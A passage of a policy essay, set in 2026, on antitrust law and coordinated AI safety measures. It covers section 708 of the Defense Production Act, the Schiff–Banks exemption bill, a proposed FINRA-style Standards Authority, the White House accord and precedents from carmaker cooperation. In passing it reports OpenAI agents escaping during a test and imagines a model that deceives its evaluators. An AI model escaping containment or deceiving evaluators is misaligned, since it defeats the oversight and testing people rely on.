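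The Justice Department and FTC's 2014 policy statement on sharing cybersecurity information didn't bind private plaintiffs, and 20 months later Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which exempts such sharing from antitrust law. According to Just Security, the Act may have done little to change what was legal and a lot to make lawyers confident about it. Companies that use the Act to share information with one another don't have to notify anyone. That seems acceptable for malware signatures, but it would be a poor model for agreements about when to release a product.

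#### Section 708 of the Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act is a 1950 law for mobilising industry. Its section 708 offers a real exemption and asks much more of companies in return:

1. The president, or an official acting for the president, finds that conditions may directly threaten national defence, which the Act defines broadly enough to include protecting critical infrastructure.
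2. Officials announce each meeting to draft an agreement at least seven days ahead. A government official chairs it, and representatives of the Justice Department and the FTC attend. The chair sends both agencies a verbatim transcript. Outsiders may submit comments, and may attend unless the subject justifies closing the meeting.
3. The agreement takes effect only if the sponsoring official certifies that it is necessary and the attorney general publishes a finding that nothing less harmful to competition would achieve its purpose. Congress receives a copy.
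4. The companies keep records of how they carry out the agreement, which officials can inspect. The agreement expires after five years unless the government renews it.

Companies that follow these rules have a defence against antitrust suits, including private ones, for what they do under the agreement. The talks between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google cannot have followed the rules, because the public learned of the talks from a news report about two months after they began.

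The procedure is slow. In 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used it to let companies coordinate supplies of protective equipment and other medical goods. The agency held a public meeting in May, and the agreement took effect in August, months after the shortages began. But section 708 also allows plans of action under an existing agreement, so developers could negotiate the general rules before an emergency and act faster once it came.

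Section 708 is less certain to cover a pause. The government has used it mainly to get more of something, such as cargo ships or medical masks, so an agreement to hold back AI models would be a new use. Coverage would also depend on a president willing to make the finding.

### The waiver dispute of September 2026

Amodei made the original request briefly, in a footnote to his 12 September essay that mentioned coordination "with government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions" (quoted by Holland & Knight). PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* describes the request as a narrow waiver for safety measures. In October, Koenig's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (2026) reported that AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown. The companies may have widened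 their request over time, or the two accounts may describe the same request differently. Even a waiver with a narrow purpose can have very broad effects, because a slowdown affects every customer.

OpenAI's Lehane thought the safety talks already under way needed no waiver. Current and former antitrust officials were also sceptical of an exemption, and Mondaq collected their various reasons.

FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said that "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that established companies would use both to keep newcomers out. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that he doubted the companies' sincerity in asking for safety rules and exemptions together. His concern about newcomers is reasonable because expensive rules and private coordination can both favour large companies. But asking for an exemption is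 poor evidence of insincerity, because the Supreme Court held in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* that industries should take arguments for special treatment to Congress.

Stanley Woodward, who was running the Antitrust Division by September, thought existing law could allow developers to cooperate on safety, and pointed to the 2014 cybersecurity statement as a model. He added that any developer with a concern "would get a meeting". A meeting might help the companies, but if it ended in an informal assurance, the public would learn nothing about what they had proposed. If they requested a business review letter instead, the Division would answer the same question on the record.

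Two former officials went further. Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, argued that existing laws already dealt with dangerous and defective products. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Antitrust Division, argued that companies didn't need to coordinate to make safe products and that the law didn't prohibit legitimate work on safety and security. Both are right about much safety work, since any company can put better filters on its own model and sharing a jailbreak is probably legal. But neither argument addresses Amodei's worry that companies that wait alone will lose customers.

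#### The Chamber of Commerce's experts

The US Chamber of Commerce, the main American business lobby, asked a panel of antitrust experts whether an agreement to slow or coordinate the release of new AI capabilities needed special protection. It published their answers on 17 November as *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed an exemption and many wanted guidance, particularly quick replies to requests for letters. One warned of a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety, and another preferred direct regulation of AI. At least one thought explicit coordination needed an exemption or guidance. The Chamber chose the panel, left out the names and gave no count, so the answers show some experts' views but not how widely they are held.

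The expert who gave the most useful answer thought the engineers' case probably prevents agencies from weighing safety against harm to competition, and that the agencies lack the expertise to do so anyway. If so, guidance can reassure a lawyer about jailbreaks and common tests, but it can't make a joint pause legal. Experts who want guidance but no exemption are therefore in effect rejecting joint pauses, unless the companies find a benefit to competition or use section 708.

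#### Replacing the guidelines

The agencies had their own reasons to write new guidance. When the Justice Department and the FTC opened a public inquiry in February 2026, Ferguson complained that withdrawing the old guidelines had left "millions of businesses in the dark". He can therefore oppose an exemption and still support clearer rules. The agencies took comments until 24 April, and several groups, including the research organisation RAND, asked them to address AI. The agencies were still revising the guidelines in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). By early December no new guidelines had been reported, so developers still had nothing to replace the old safe harbours.

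### The Schiff–Banks bill

On 23 July 2026, U.S. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*. The bill lists six kinds of AI security risk, including help with biological or cyber weapons, theft of models by hostile countries, and AI that escapes human control. It would exempt companies from antitrust law when they share information and assistance about these risks, or when they agree to delay or limit the release, training, use or testing of AI to reduce them. Testing can itself be risky, as when the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped during a test.

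Just Security's contributors, who helped shape the bill, give an example of cooperation it could allow. The government asks developers for a voluntary 30-day review before they release a frontier model. Several might offer 90 days if their competitors did the same, but agreeing to this would look like colluding to delay products.

A company that relied on the exemption would have to prove in court that it had acted in good faith and that no more than an insubstantial part of its conduct served another purpose. If A and B chose a three-month delay partly because it suited their launch calendars, they could lose the exemption. Before starting any joint delay, they would also have to tell the head of the Antitrust Division which risk they were addressing and what they planned to restrict.

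Developers could start coordinating as soon as they had sent the notice, without waiting for an answer. The bill would also bar the government from releasing the notice to the public. A subscriber who saw two developers delay releases might suspect an agreement, but could not get the notice from the Justice Department. Just Security argues that the burden of proof and the notice make abuse highly unlikely. This seems too confident, since a burden of proof matters only once somebody has sued, and few people would have reason to sue over an agreement kept secret.

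#### How the text changed

The exemption became broader in some ways as its sponsors revised it. Representative Bob Latta's June draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), required companies to notify both the attorney general and the FTC of a joint delay. The July bill dropped the requirement to notify the FTC. Latta's draft also protected exchanging information to coordinate a delay, whereas the July bill expressly protects the agreement to delay.

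The change to the government's power to intervene matters more. Under Latta's draft, companies had no immunity if officials determined that they were "unreasonably engaging in anticompetitive acts", even if they acted in good faith. Under the July bill, the attorney general can stop a good-faith agreement only by showing that it is likely to increase AI security risks overall. Suppose A and B honestly think that a nine-month delay is safer than a three-month one, although three months would remove nearly all the danger. Latta's draft gave officials a way to object to the extra six months, but the July bill probably doesn't.

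Ordinary competition law doesn't let the attorney general ask a court to stop an agreement because it leaves the public less safe. The July bill would, for example if A and B adopted a common limit weaker than the rules each had followed alone. But a hospital or a rival developer couldn't bring that claim, and would have trouble persuading the attorney general to bring it without knowing that the agreement existed.

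#### The defence bill

The sponsors tried to attach the exemption to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as must-pass legislation. The Congressional Record (2026) shows that Schiff and Banks filed an amendment on 13 July and that the Senate ordered it to lie on the table, which meant senators could still take it up later. In September, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defence legislation earlier in the year. Whatever they had secured had not become law.

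The defence bill then stalled. On 15 October, Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026) was still comparing the House-passed text with a Senate committee's version. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, and The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described the bill's future as uncertain. On 1 December, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that lawmakers were still trying to add restrictions on AI chip exports. Until the negotiators finish, outsiders can't know whether the final text will contain an antitrust exemption.

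The separate bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), had not advanced far either. It had nine sponsors from both parties and went to the Judiciary Committee. If Congress does not pass it before its term ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. They may well do so, because one of them, George Whitesides, now co-chairs a new House caucus on AI safety.

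### Immunity in exchange for visibility

An antitrust exemption means companies no longer have to justify their coordination to a competition court, so it seems reasonable to require them to explain it to another body that can question them at least as well. Companies want the legal certainty an exemption provides, so they have a reason to accept conditions.

Conditional immunity could also make pauses work better. Felstead noted that the features that keep a pause in place also help to prove an illegal agreement. Companies therefore have an incentive to leave their arrangements vague and unwritten, which makes them less effective. An exemption would let them write down exactly what they had promised and have someone verify it. The exemption could require Felstead's suggested safeguards: an independent tester and objective criteria for starting a pause.

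Some companies might refuse the bargain and continue to talk in private, but they would still risk a lawsuit, and *Buist* has shown that plaintiffs don't need a leaked document to start one. A Congress able to write good conditions could also simply require the pause itself, which would be better for a permanent rule. Conditional immunity is more useful as a temporary measure for dangers that appear faster than Congress can legislate.

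Five conditions follow from the ways in which a joint limit can go wrong.

#### Scope

The exemption should cover a named danger, the models that pose it and the steps needed to reduce it. It should exclude prices, customers and any launch date that the danger doesn't affect, and leave every member free to take stricter precautions. This prevents a pause over hacking from growing into a general slowdown. The drawback is that new dangers can fall outside the definition. If two developers have permission to delay models that fail a hacking test, and then find one that deceives its evaluators, they need new permission before they can act together on it.

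#### Expiry

A joint pause could end after 90 days unless officials renewed it, and the law allowing such pauses could expire after three years unless Congress renewed it. The need for renewal would force the companies to show what they had done with the time and stop an emergency measure from continuing out of habit. But laws can expire for reasons unrelated to their merits. The cybersecurity exemption lapsed for about six weeks in the autumn of 2025 during a government shutdown, which left companies unsure whether they could keep sharing information. Existing agreements should therefore get a short grace period if the law lapses.

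#### Records

Minutes help expose safety reasons that executives invent afterwards. The July bill gives companies some incentive to keep minutes, since they would have to prove their good faith, but each company could keep the flattering documents and avoid writing unflattering ones. A full record sent to the government, as under section 708, is more reliable, but it also makes staff less frank and gives hackers another target. Working jailbreaks and test questions can go in a separate, more secure file.

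#### A public official present

An official who attends the companies' meetings can stop a conversation that drifts from a failed test to a launch date, and can later testify about it. The official needs technical advisers, because a competition lawyer may not notice when an innocent-sounding test score reveals how far ahead a company is. Attendance is slow to arrange, and officials who meet the same executives every week may come to share their view of the problem. Officials can also bring political pressure to the meetings. To limit these risks, the official should report regularly to Congress, and the companies should not be able to treat the official's silence as approval. For urgent jailbreaks, the companies could hold a call without the official if they log it and notify the official the next working day.

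#### Open membership

Cohere's chief executive has called the leading companies' cooperation a cartel. The accusation would be easier to answer if any developer that met published requirements could join. Just Security stresses that the July bill would protect small developers as well as large ones. The bill would let small developers cooperate with each other, but it wouldn't get them into their larger competitors' meetings. Opening those meetings has risks, since any new member could leak a jailbreak, and a careless one might push for a weaker standard. A developer could have a say on the common test but receive the most dangerous material only after showing that it could protect it.

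Section 708 already comes close to meeting most of these conditions, and the July bill meets few of them.

| Condition | Section 708 | July 2026 bill |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | An approved agreement, and a finding that nothing less harmful to competition would work | Six listed kinds of risk; companies state the risk and the restriction |
| Expiry | Five years, renewable | None |
| Records | Transcripts of drafting meetings, then records that officials can inspect | None required |
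| Public official present | Yes, when companies draft the agreement | No; the Antitrust Division receives a notice of joint delays |
| Open membership | Outsiders can comment and attend open meetings, but have no right to join | No rule |

A joint pause should meet all five conditions, but some kinds of coordination need fewer. For warnings about jailbreaks, a clear scope and a log that officials can inspect would probably be enough, because a heavier procedure would delay repairs. A common test also needs open membership and regular review, since it can keep smaller companies out of the market.

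The public also needs to know about any agreement to pause. Congress could amend the July bill to require the Antitrust Division to publish the companies' names, the general danger and the length of the delay within two days of receiving a notice. The technical details could stay secret. A hospital waiting for the delayed model would then know whom to ask about it, and a rival developer could tell Congress that the limit was too weak.

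## Industry standards bodies: who writes the rules and how

A rival developer that thinks a safety limit is too weak would do better to help write it than to complain to Congress afterwards. Whether it can take part depends on what kind of organisation writes the limit.

| Organisation | What it does | Who has to follow its rules | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private pact | Its parties promise one another to act in a certain way | The parties | A and B's three-month limit |
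| Trade association | Promotes its members' shared interests | Members, but usually only as a condition of joining | The Frontier Model Forum |
| Standards body | Writes technical rules that anyone may adopt | Nobody, until a buyer, insurer or legislature insists on them | The engineering society that writes the US boiler code |
| Self-regulatory organisation | Writes rules for its members, inspects them and punishes breaches | Members, and sometimes the law makes a whole industry join | FINRA |

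The categories overlap. The Frontier Model Forum is mainly a trade association, but its members' agreement to share threat information is a pact. A standards body can also have more power than its voluntary rules suggest. If a city copies an electrical code into its building law, every builder there must follow the code.

The body that grew out of the private talks between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would call itself a standards authority, but its founders modelled it on FINRA, a self-regulatory organisation. FINRA works as it does largely because a public agency backs it.

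### How the SEC supervises FINRA

FINRA writes and enforces rules for American brokerage firms, licenses the people who work for them and monitors markets for manipulation. It is a private non-profit funded by its members' fees (Constellation Research, *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?*, 2026). Its authority comes from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which "essentially farms out oversight" to it (Claims Journal, *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models*, 2026).

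Federal law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to join FINRA, so a broker can't escape the rules by resigning. When FINRA wants to change an important rule, it files the text with the SEC, which publishes it, takes comments from anyone and then approves or rejects it. FINRA can fine, suspend or expel a firm, and the firm can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. The SEC also inspects FINRA and can remove its officers. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian research group, calls the SEC's role a "public backstop".

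Some critics think even this is too little. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) notes that the newspaper had earlier argued for abolishing such bodies, calling them opaque and unaccountable, but concludes that one might suit AI. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling Alpine Securities before the SEC could review the decision, because expulsion would probably have put the firm out of business before any public official had looked at the case.

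### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The idea of copying FINRA is older than Hassabis's July essay. Thomas (2026) proposed a federally supervised version in April, and Google adopted the structure in June. In August, the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) listed Hassabis, Senator Dave McCormick and Treasury Secretary Bessent among the idea's backers and described it as a middle option between free markets and direct regulation.

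TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* describes Hassabis's version. Most of the board would be independent technical experts, joined by representatives of industry, government and open-source developers. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, models would have to pass them before being deployed in the US market. The rules would cover every frontier-class model, open or closed, from any country, but exempt start-ups and academic systems. Hassabis didn't explain how an American body would get Chinese developers to take part.

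The plan that The Information revealed in September is less ambitious. The three companies tentatively call the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The fullest public summary is 李 (2026), *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. The Authority would support outside testing before deployment, write rules for reporting safety incidents, specify how developers should carry out their existing voluntary promises, and certify auditors. The working group had not settled whether the Authority would also test models itself. Some members thought the government's testing office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, lacked the resources to do all the testing, but nobody had decided how the two would divide the work.

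Membership was undecided as well. The working group did not expect Meta or most open-source developers to be in the first round of evaluations, although the standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. The Authority would choose the benchmarks that determine which models are covered. The founders would therefore start by writing rules for themselves, along with the test for when those rules apply to other developers.

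Hassabis wanted industry to provide most of the money, but the founders have not published a budget or said how they would share the cost. As Stan noted in September, they also have not explained what the Authority could do to a company that broke its rules.

Neither the three companies nor any major news organisation has confirmed claims that the Authority formally launched in early October. As of early December 2026, the safest assumption is that it is still only a plan.

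| Feature | FINRA | The planned Authority |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for nearly all firms that serve the public | Voluntary; criteria undecided |
| New rules | The SEC publishes them, takes comments and decides | No public agency would approve them |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension, expulsion | Not announced |
| Appeals | To the SEC, then a federal court | Not announced |
| Board | More public than industry members | Not announced; Hassabis wanted an independent majority |
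| Outside inspection | The SEC inspects FINRA and can remove officers | None by government |

The founders could supply some of the missing features in the Authority's charter. They could publish draft rules for comment, give outsiders a majority on the board, let an arbitrator hear appeals, and sign contracts that allow fines. But they can't make a competitor join, and they can usually rewrite the charter later. Only Congress or, to a lesser extent, the administration could create a public agency with a veto. According to 李's summary, the White House told the companies to reach a consensus among themselves before the government got further involved. 李 also reports that an earlier plan for a joint public and private body stalled after Zuckerberg and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, opposed it.

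### The White House accord of 29 September

Zuckerberg and Huang did sign the White House accord five days after the report on the Authority. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists others who attended the meeting without signing, including Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos. The one-page document sets out four layers of control, which The National Law Review describes:

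1. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. The areas include cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company acts on them.

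No agency enforces these layers or the companies' promise to meet regularly on standards, and companies face no penalties for ignoring either. The accord has no rules on who counts as an independent auditor or what an audit must test, and companies don't have to publish the results. A developer could therefore hire a friendly auditor, limit the audit to a narrow question and announce a passing result.

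On 3 December, officials from the administration's AI task force met the signatories and the White House announced dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports them:

| Date | What the companies agreed |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
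| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

The dates make it easier for outsiders to notice a failure. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) described them as speedy. But the companies will hire auditors a month before they must have minimum standards for those auditors to use, and quite possibly before the Authority exists to certify auditors. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) also lists the January dates for control standards and board reviews. These standards are internal, so six companies could meet the deadline with six different sets of rules.

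The accord may have some legal force by another route. In a later commentary, the Cato Institute notes that the Federal Trade Commission might act against a company that publicly promises controls and doesn't have them. It would be fairly easy to prove that a company had hired no auditor, but much harder to prove that its controls were not "robust", because nobody has defined the word. Cato worries more that the vagueness gives officials too much freedom to punish companies. It cites export controls, which the government had already used against Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Clear rules approved in advance by an agency would help with both problems, since companies would know what they had to do and officials would have to show that they hadn't done it.

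### What four court cases require of private rule-makers

For decades, American courts have heard disputes over private groups that write rules for their own industries. Four Supreme Court cases are especially useful for designing the Authority or the accord's meetings.

#### Notice, reasons and a hearing

Harold Silver, a securities dealer in Dallas, was not a member of the New York Stock Exchange, but his firms relied on private telephone lines to companies that were. In 1959 the Exchange ordered its members to cut the lines. It gave Silver no warning and refused to tell him why.

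In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the Court accepted that the duty Congress had given exchanges to police their members could excuse some conduct that would otherwise be an illegal boycott. That duty did not excuse cutting off Silver without notice, an explanation or a chance to reply. The SEC had no power at the time to review such decisions, so competition law was the main check on them. The Court also thought that an exchange required to state its reasons would be less likely to act on bad ones.

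The Court later narrowed the rule in *Northwest Wholesale Stationers*, the 1985 case on group boycotts, holding that an unfair procedure doesn't by itself make an exclusion illegal. Silver was entitled to a hearing because the Exchange wanted protection from competition law and had to justify it. No such protection is available to the Authority yet, but it should still give a developer written reasons and a hearing before refusing it membership or a certificate, if only because a rejected developer would otherwise reasonably suspect that its competitors wanted it out of the market.

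#### No rivals as judges

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers writes a boiler code that most states have made law. In 1971 a small company called Hydrolevel, whose device for shutting off a boiler when its water runs low included a time delay, won an important customer from McDonnell & Miller, the dominant maker of such devices. A vice-president of McDonnell & Miller was also vice-chairman of the society's subcommittee on the part of the code that covered them. He and the subcommittee's chairman helped to draft a letter asking the society about time delays, and the chairman then drafted the society's reply, which implied that a delay could be dangerous. McDonnell & Miller used the reply to discourage customers from buying Hydrolevel's device.

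In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), the Supreme Court held the society itself liable, although it had not approved the scheme or gained from it. The two men had used its reputation, and the society was in the best position to stop them.

Controlling one interpretation of the code was enough in that case, without changing the code itself. The same could happen if developer D asked the Authority whether a new way of detecting misuse met its standard, and an engineer from developer A drafted the answer. The Authority should bar competitors' employees from working on such questions, publish each question with the names of those who answered it, and let D ask different people for a second opinion.

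Independence will be hard to arrange in such a small field. 李 names two people whom the working group discussed as scientific advisers, but cautions that the group had not approached everyone on its list. Beth Barnes runs METR, which evaluates developers' models and might want a certificate from the Authority. Paul Christiano sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation and advises the government's testing office. Both have these ties because they know the subject unusually well. The Authority could use their advice on test methods but keep them out of decisions about METR or OpenAI.

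#### Votes that nobody can pack

The National Fire Protection Association publishes an electrical code that many state and local governments adopt. In 1980 an expert panel approved a proposal to allow plastic pipe for electrical wires, which would compete with steel pipe. The proposal then needed a simple majority at the annual meeting. Steel companies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against it. Allied Tube, the largest maker of steel pipe for wiring, brought sales agents, employees who had nothing to do with electrical products, and an executive's wife. Group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell them how to vote. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390.

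The association's board found that the steel companies had got around its rules without breaking them. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the US Supreme Court still refused to treat the companies' campaign as lobbying protected from antitrust liability. It recognised that a standard can help buyers, but only if experts judge products on their merits and the procedure stops companies with something to lose from biasing the result.

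If a standards body's three founders hold all the votes, they can control its standards without packing a meeting with supporters. The traditional American test of balance for safety standards is that no single interest group should make up more than a third of voters. By that test, developers should share the vote with groups such as hospitals, security researchers, insurers and business customers. Adding Meta and Cohere would help with competition among developers but wouldn't give hospitals a vote.

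#### Supervision with a veto

North Carolina's dental board was a state agency with eight members, six of them practising dentists elected by other dentists. When beauticians and shopping-mall kiosks began whitening teeth and charging less than dentists did, dentists complained, mostly about the prices. The board sent at least 47 letters ordering the new providers and their suppliers to stop, and the providers left the market.

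In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the board argued that competition law didn't apply to it because it was part of the state. The US Supreme Court disagreed, ruling that a board controlled by active competitors has that immunity only if the state actively supervises it. The supervisor must not be a competitor, must have the power to veto or change the board's decisions, and must actually review their substance as well as the procedure behind them.

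The case is about immunity granted by states, whereas a national AI body would have to get immunity from Congress. The four requirements are still a good test of whether any government is really supervising such a body. The SEC satisfies them for FINRA's important rules, but the White House does not satisfy them for the accord. Officials have met the companies and agreed on dates, but they have not claimed any power to reject a standard as too weak or excessive.

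### A threshold that a smaller developer can't afford

Suppose the Authority exists and its members vote for a new rule. Any model that can break into a well-defended network must pass an outside test that costs $20 million, and its developer must monitor all use of it. Each of the three founders earns $20 billion a year. Developer D earns $50 million. Developer E publishes its models' weights, so anyone can run the models on their own computers and E can't monitor their use.

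The test costs each founder 0.1% of its annual revenue and costs D 40%. But D's small revenue doesn't make its model any less dangerous to, for example, a power company attacked with it. So the Authority should keep the requirement and make the test affordable. If the four companies pooled the $80 million for their tests and paid in proportion to revenue, D would pay about $67,000 and each founder about $26.6 million. If the founders refused to pay the extra $6.6 million each, D would have reason to doubt how much they cared about the danger.

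Hassabis's plan to exempt start-ups would also solve D's problem, but it would disadvantage the power company. Exempting models below the threshold, whoever makes them, would be better.

E could not monitor its users however much it spent, so its ability to comply depends largely on whether the rule prescribes a result or a method. A rule about results could require that attackers fail to get useful help from the model even after they spend a given amount on retraining it. E might be able to meet that requirement, perhaps by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. If the rule requires monitoring, E could not comply even if it found another safeguard that worked just as well.

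If E can't meet a rule about results either, I see no good argument for letting it release the weights just because a refusal helps its competitors. The founders would then have voted for a rule that protects both the public and their own sales. But an outsider would see the same thing if the founders had ignored a cheaper safeguard. Since they profit either way, their assurance that they looked for one is weak evidence.

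The four cases suggest ways to strengthen that assurance. Before the vote, the Authority would publish its estimate of what the rule would cost companies of different sizes, along with the evidence of danger. D and E would get a hearing and written answers. Developers would hold at most a third of the votes, and no competitor's employee would decide whether E's safeguard was good enough. Someone outside the industry would then review the threshold and could send it back for being too strict or too lax. The Authority could adopt all of this voluntarily except the outside review, which needs a reviewer whom the founders can't dismiss.

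E could ignore a voluntary rule, but it would lose that freedom in practice if cloud companies or insurers began to insist on the Authority's certificate. It might then have a claim like the plastic pipe maker's. But *Allied Tube* concerned harm that the standard caused in the market on its own. If Congress copied the threshold into law, the protection for lobbying would make it much harder for E to sue over the resulting harm. E therefore needs its hearing while the rule is still private.

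### The capture charge and the industry's answer

Regulatory capture means that rules meant to protect the public come to serve the companies they regulate. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, criticized Amodei's November proposals as regulatory capture. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reproduces his remarks from Axios. Sacks argued that large developers can absorb the fixed costs of such rules, especially when they sell a single family of models, but that the rules would not work for the many small custom models businesses now use.

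The arithmetic supports him if every custom model counts as a new one. At $20 million a test, a company with 40 custom models would pay $800 million, while a company with one large model would pay $20 million. The arithmetic supports him much less if only models above a high threshold need the test, because most custom models would fall below it. So a dispute about capture can depend on whether a retrained model counts as new, which the Authority would decide.

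AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* applies the charge to the accord. It argues that the signatories promised to do things they already do, and notes that the accord says it may make sense to turn these steps into law. If Congress does so, the paper argues, the signatories will have written the law and complied with it in advance, while smaller and open-weight developers will have to build the same internal processes from scratch.

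The second half of this is a fair warning. But the same article criticizes the companies for asking for less in the accord than they had demanded in public, and a vague page with no required tests would do little to keep competitors out. The signatories also have different interests. Nvidia, for example, sells chips to many of the developers that expensive rules would hurt. The danger of capture is greater in the later meetings, where the companies will decide how to interpret the accord. The Cato Institute notes that smaller companies are not represented in those meetings.

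The industry's best answer is that its leaders have repeatedly asked for rules they wouldn't control. Amodei wants the government to be able to halt training or block releases, including Anthropic's, and wrote that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law". The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that he also asked Congress for compulsory risk assessments and outside evaluators inside the companies. A company that only wanted a friendly regulator would be unlikely to ask for one that could stop its next model. Sacks could reply that a compulsory rule keeps competitors out better than a voluntary one. That is true, but it concerns what the rule costs and whom it covers, and it would apply to any safety law, whoever asked for it.

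A second answer is that small models can be dangerous too. AI safety advocates have long made this point about models that people can download and strip of their safeguards. It is a good argument against a blanket exemption for small developers, but it doesn't show that a particular threshold is right. It is also more convincing from people who don't sell a competing model.

Motives are hard to prove, so it would be more useful to track the rules' effects. The Authority could publish each year how many models its standards had delayed or changed, and which developers made them. The charge of capture would look weaker if the founders' own models sometimes failed. If only newcomers' models failed, someone with access to the test results should find out why.

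Hashim and colleagues describe three bills in Congress that would each create a new regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. Two of them rely on independent verification organisations, private bodies that a public agency would oversee, much as the SEC oversees FINRA. The strictest, the SAFE AI Act, would put government evaluators inside the companies, but most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. Developers will have to follow some standard in the meantime, and only they are currently writing one.

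## What private safety coordination did in other industries

Competing carmakers, chemical companies, nuclear operators and social media companies wrote safety rules in private before AI developers did, and court records and studies show some of the results. German carmakers used technical meetings to avoid competing on how well their cars cleaned exhaust. Nuclear operators probably made their plants safer by confidentially inspecting each other.

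### American carmakers and smog

By the early 1950s, scientists had traced much of the smog over Los Angeles to cars. In July 1955 the American carmakers agreed to share patents and technical data on devices that could reduce the smog. Time's *Autos* reported in 1969 that the federal government had encouraged the companies to develop pollution controls together.

The agreement also barred each company from announcing a device or releasing information about it unless the others consented, according to the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California in *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* (1973). A company that solved the problem first therefore couldn't advertise the fact, which removed much of the reward for solving it.

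Fifteen states later alleged that the companies had also agreed on installation dates. One device fed fumes from the crankcase back into the engine. The State of Washington's *Motion for Leave to File Complaint and Complaint* (1970) alleges that carmakers could have installed it nationwide on 1962 models, and that some were willing to, but that they agreed to wait until 1963.

California's pollution board could require pollution-control devices on cars, but it depended on the carmakers to tell it what was feasible until 1964, when it approved exhaust devices from independent suppliers. Under state law, that approval made exhaust controls compulsory on 1966 models. The carmakers had said they would need until 1967, but they met the earlier date with their own designs. This suggests that the regulator could not rely on their joint estimate, though it doesn't prove that they had agreed to stall.

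A grand jury investigated the carmakers for eighteen months and indicted nobody. The Justice Department then brought a civil suit in January 1969, and the states said they had known nothing of the arrangement before then. The companies settled in October without admitting anything. According to Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc* (1982), the settlement barred them from sharing confidential emissions technology or conspiring to present a united front to regulators. Many states and cities wanted a trial instead. The district court heard their objections at a public hearing but approved the settlement, as recorded in *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (1970). The Justice Department kept the grand jury's evidence, and people suing for damages could ask for it if they showed good cause.

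The states then demanded that the companies fit pollution controls to cars already on the road. In 1973 the judge refused, even assuming that the carmakers had agreed to delay such controls. He reasoned that smog is a nuisance, whereas competition law protects only competition. The appeals court agreed three years later, in a case involving 22 states, because the harm was "environmental, not economic in the antitrust sense" (Environmental Law Reporter's *In Re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* (1976)). So competition law ended the agreement but provided no remedy for the people who had breathed the smog.

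In 1981 the Justice Department and the carmakers tried to let restrictions in the settlement lapse. The Center for Auto Safety, an advocacy group, objected, and the court set the deal aside because the parties had skipped the required public notice. The court's *Modified Final Judgment* (1982) was looser than the original but still quite strict. It allowed joint research, banned agreements to delay installing pollution controls, and required the companies to give the Antitrust Division a copy of any agreement to restrict publicity about their research. The judgment expired after five years.

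Those terms would suit AI developers fairly well, with one change. Unlike delaying a pollution control, which makes the air dirtier, delaying a model's release may make people safer. The AI equivalent of what the carmakers allegedly did would be an agreement to delay a safeguard or not to disclose one.

### German carmakers and the size of a tank

Diesel cars can remove nitrogen oxides from their exhaust by spraying it with AdBlue, a urea solution stored in a separate tank. Spraying more can make the exhaust cleaner, but the driver has to refill the tank sooner. Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group, which includes Audi and Porsche, held regular technical meetings to develop these systems.

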